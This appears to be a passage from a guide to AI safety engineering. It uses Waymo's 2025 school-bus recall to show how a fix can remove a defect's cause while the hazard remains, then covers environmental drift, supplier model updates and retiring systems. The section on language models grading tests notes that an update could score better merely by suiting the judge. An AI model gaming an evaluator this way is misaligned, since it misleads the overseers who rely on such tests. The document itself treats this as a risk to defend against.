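American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then misclassified themselves as blocking a stopped school bus and drove on. The feature had not changed, so to catch the error, an impact analysis would have had to trace the new predictions to every function that used them.

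Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. This was the first event the company later linked to this fault. The same month, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while investigating a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and all the cars had it by 17 November. The release also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which makes it harder to measure the effect of the fix alone.

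The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of these cars may not have had the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so.

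On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars. It said the fix was sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That month it also collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). School Transportation News reported a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January.

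On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to check whether Waymo's fix had worked. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's published totals include at least 14 violations before 5 November 2025 and at most about ten after it, so NHTSA is probably also counting incidents that happened later or elsewhere.

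Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This is encouraging, but schools close in summer and not every violation leads to a citation. Any improvement may also be due more to later software than to the recall fix.

### What would have shown that the fix worked

In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update but gave no violation rate. Three kinds of evidence would have been more convincing.

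Waymo could have tested whether the fix removed the known fault by replaying the recorded violations with the old and new software. In a successful test, the old version would drive on and the new one would wait, including in variations with different buses, lights and traffic.

It could also have published the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, so the district could have checked the count independently. If the cars had been passing one stopped bus in 100, about 300 encounters without a violation would show that the rate had fallen, and about 3,000 would show that it had fallen to less than a tenth of what it was. If there were one violation, it would take about 4,700 encounters to show the larger drop.

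Finally, Waymo could have given the cause of every remaining violation. It linked only 12 citations to the fault in the recall, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. The January incident involved a mistake by a remote assistant. The fix may well have corrected the fault in the recall, but it did not ensure that the cars waited for school buses. A recall that defines the defect by its cause can correct that cause while the hazard remains, so the team should test the safety claim as well as the repaired code.

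Until that evidence existed, Waymo could have avoided school routes for a few hours a day. According to NHTSA, it accepted a comparable limit in its flooding recall, when it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a remedy. A fault in Waymo's software can affect its whole fleet of thousands of cars until the company installs a new version. Human drivers break the same law, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, but one driver's mistake does not spread to other cars.

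### Changes nobody chose

A system can also become less safe when its own software stays the same.

| Change | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The town moves a crossing | The shuttle expects pedestrians in the wrong place | Have the council give notice, and survey the road before driving it |
| A hospital buys a new scanner | Sharper or noisier images alter the model's answers | Run the model silently on the new scanner's images |
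| Doctors order blood tests earlier | A sepsis model that relies on those orders raises more alerts | Repeat the local check whenever practice changes |
| A supplier updates its model | The same input produces a different answer | Keep the approved version until the new one has passed the team's tests |

The effects can be hard to notice. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can become less accurate while the computer running it appears to be working normally. According to *AEGIS*, a gradual decline isn't a reportable event in the United States, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's database of adverse events. Drift detection can help, but the people who buy scanners or redesign junctions often know about a change before any data arrives. The operator should therefore ask them to report planned changes, and apply the same six steps to those changes as to its own.

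An operator that uses a supplier's model needs a contract covering changes to it, as well as tests. If a hospital uses a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the hospital cannot restore the old version. The contract should specify the version, require notice of any replacement and keep the old version available while the hospital tests the new one. The hospital can also run the same few hundred test cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

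If a language model grades the answers in these tests, it needs checking too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that models from different families can share errors and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen with an AI judge. Otherwise, an update could score better just because it suits the judge.

### Retiring the system

An operator should withdraw a system when it no longer meets its acceptance criterion and neither a repair nor a tighter operating limit will fix that. The operator should also withdraw it when they can no longer tell whether it is safe, for example because the supplier has stopped providing updates or a new scanner has made the old test results irrelevant. Another reason is that a safer replacement is available at a reasonable cost. It is best to write these conditions into the safety case before release, when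 nobody yet depends on the system.

Retiring a system can also create hazards. If the shuttle stops running, patients still have to reach the hospital, so the company needs buses and drivers ready before the last trip. In the chemical plant, other software may use the learned estimate of the tank's level, and could keep acting on the last value it received after the estimator is shut down. Staff who take over a task may need practice if the system has been doing it for years. The operator can run the replacement alongside the old system for a while, then transfer the function at a quiet time.

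After retiring a system, the operator should remove the model from every vehicle, server and backup unit that could start it by mistake, but keep one secure copy. The operator should also keep the training settings, records of where the data came from, test results, safety case, incident reports and logs of the system's decisions in service. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market.

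Some operators will need to keep a retired system for longer. If a patient's cancer appears years after a screening model cleared her scan, investigators will want to run the same version on the same image. The hospital should therefore preserve the model's weights, the software that prepared the image, and a computer, or an emulation of one, that can still run them. Privacy law may limit how long the hospital can keep the scans, so the hospital should settle that before it switches the system off.
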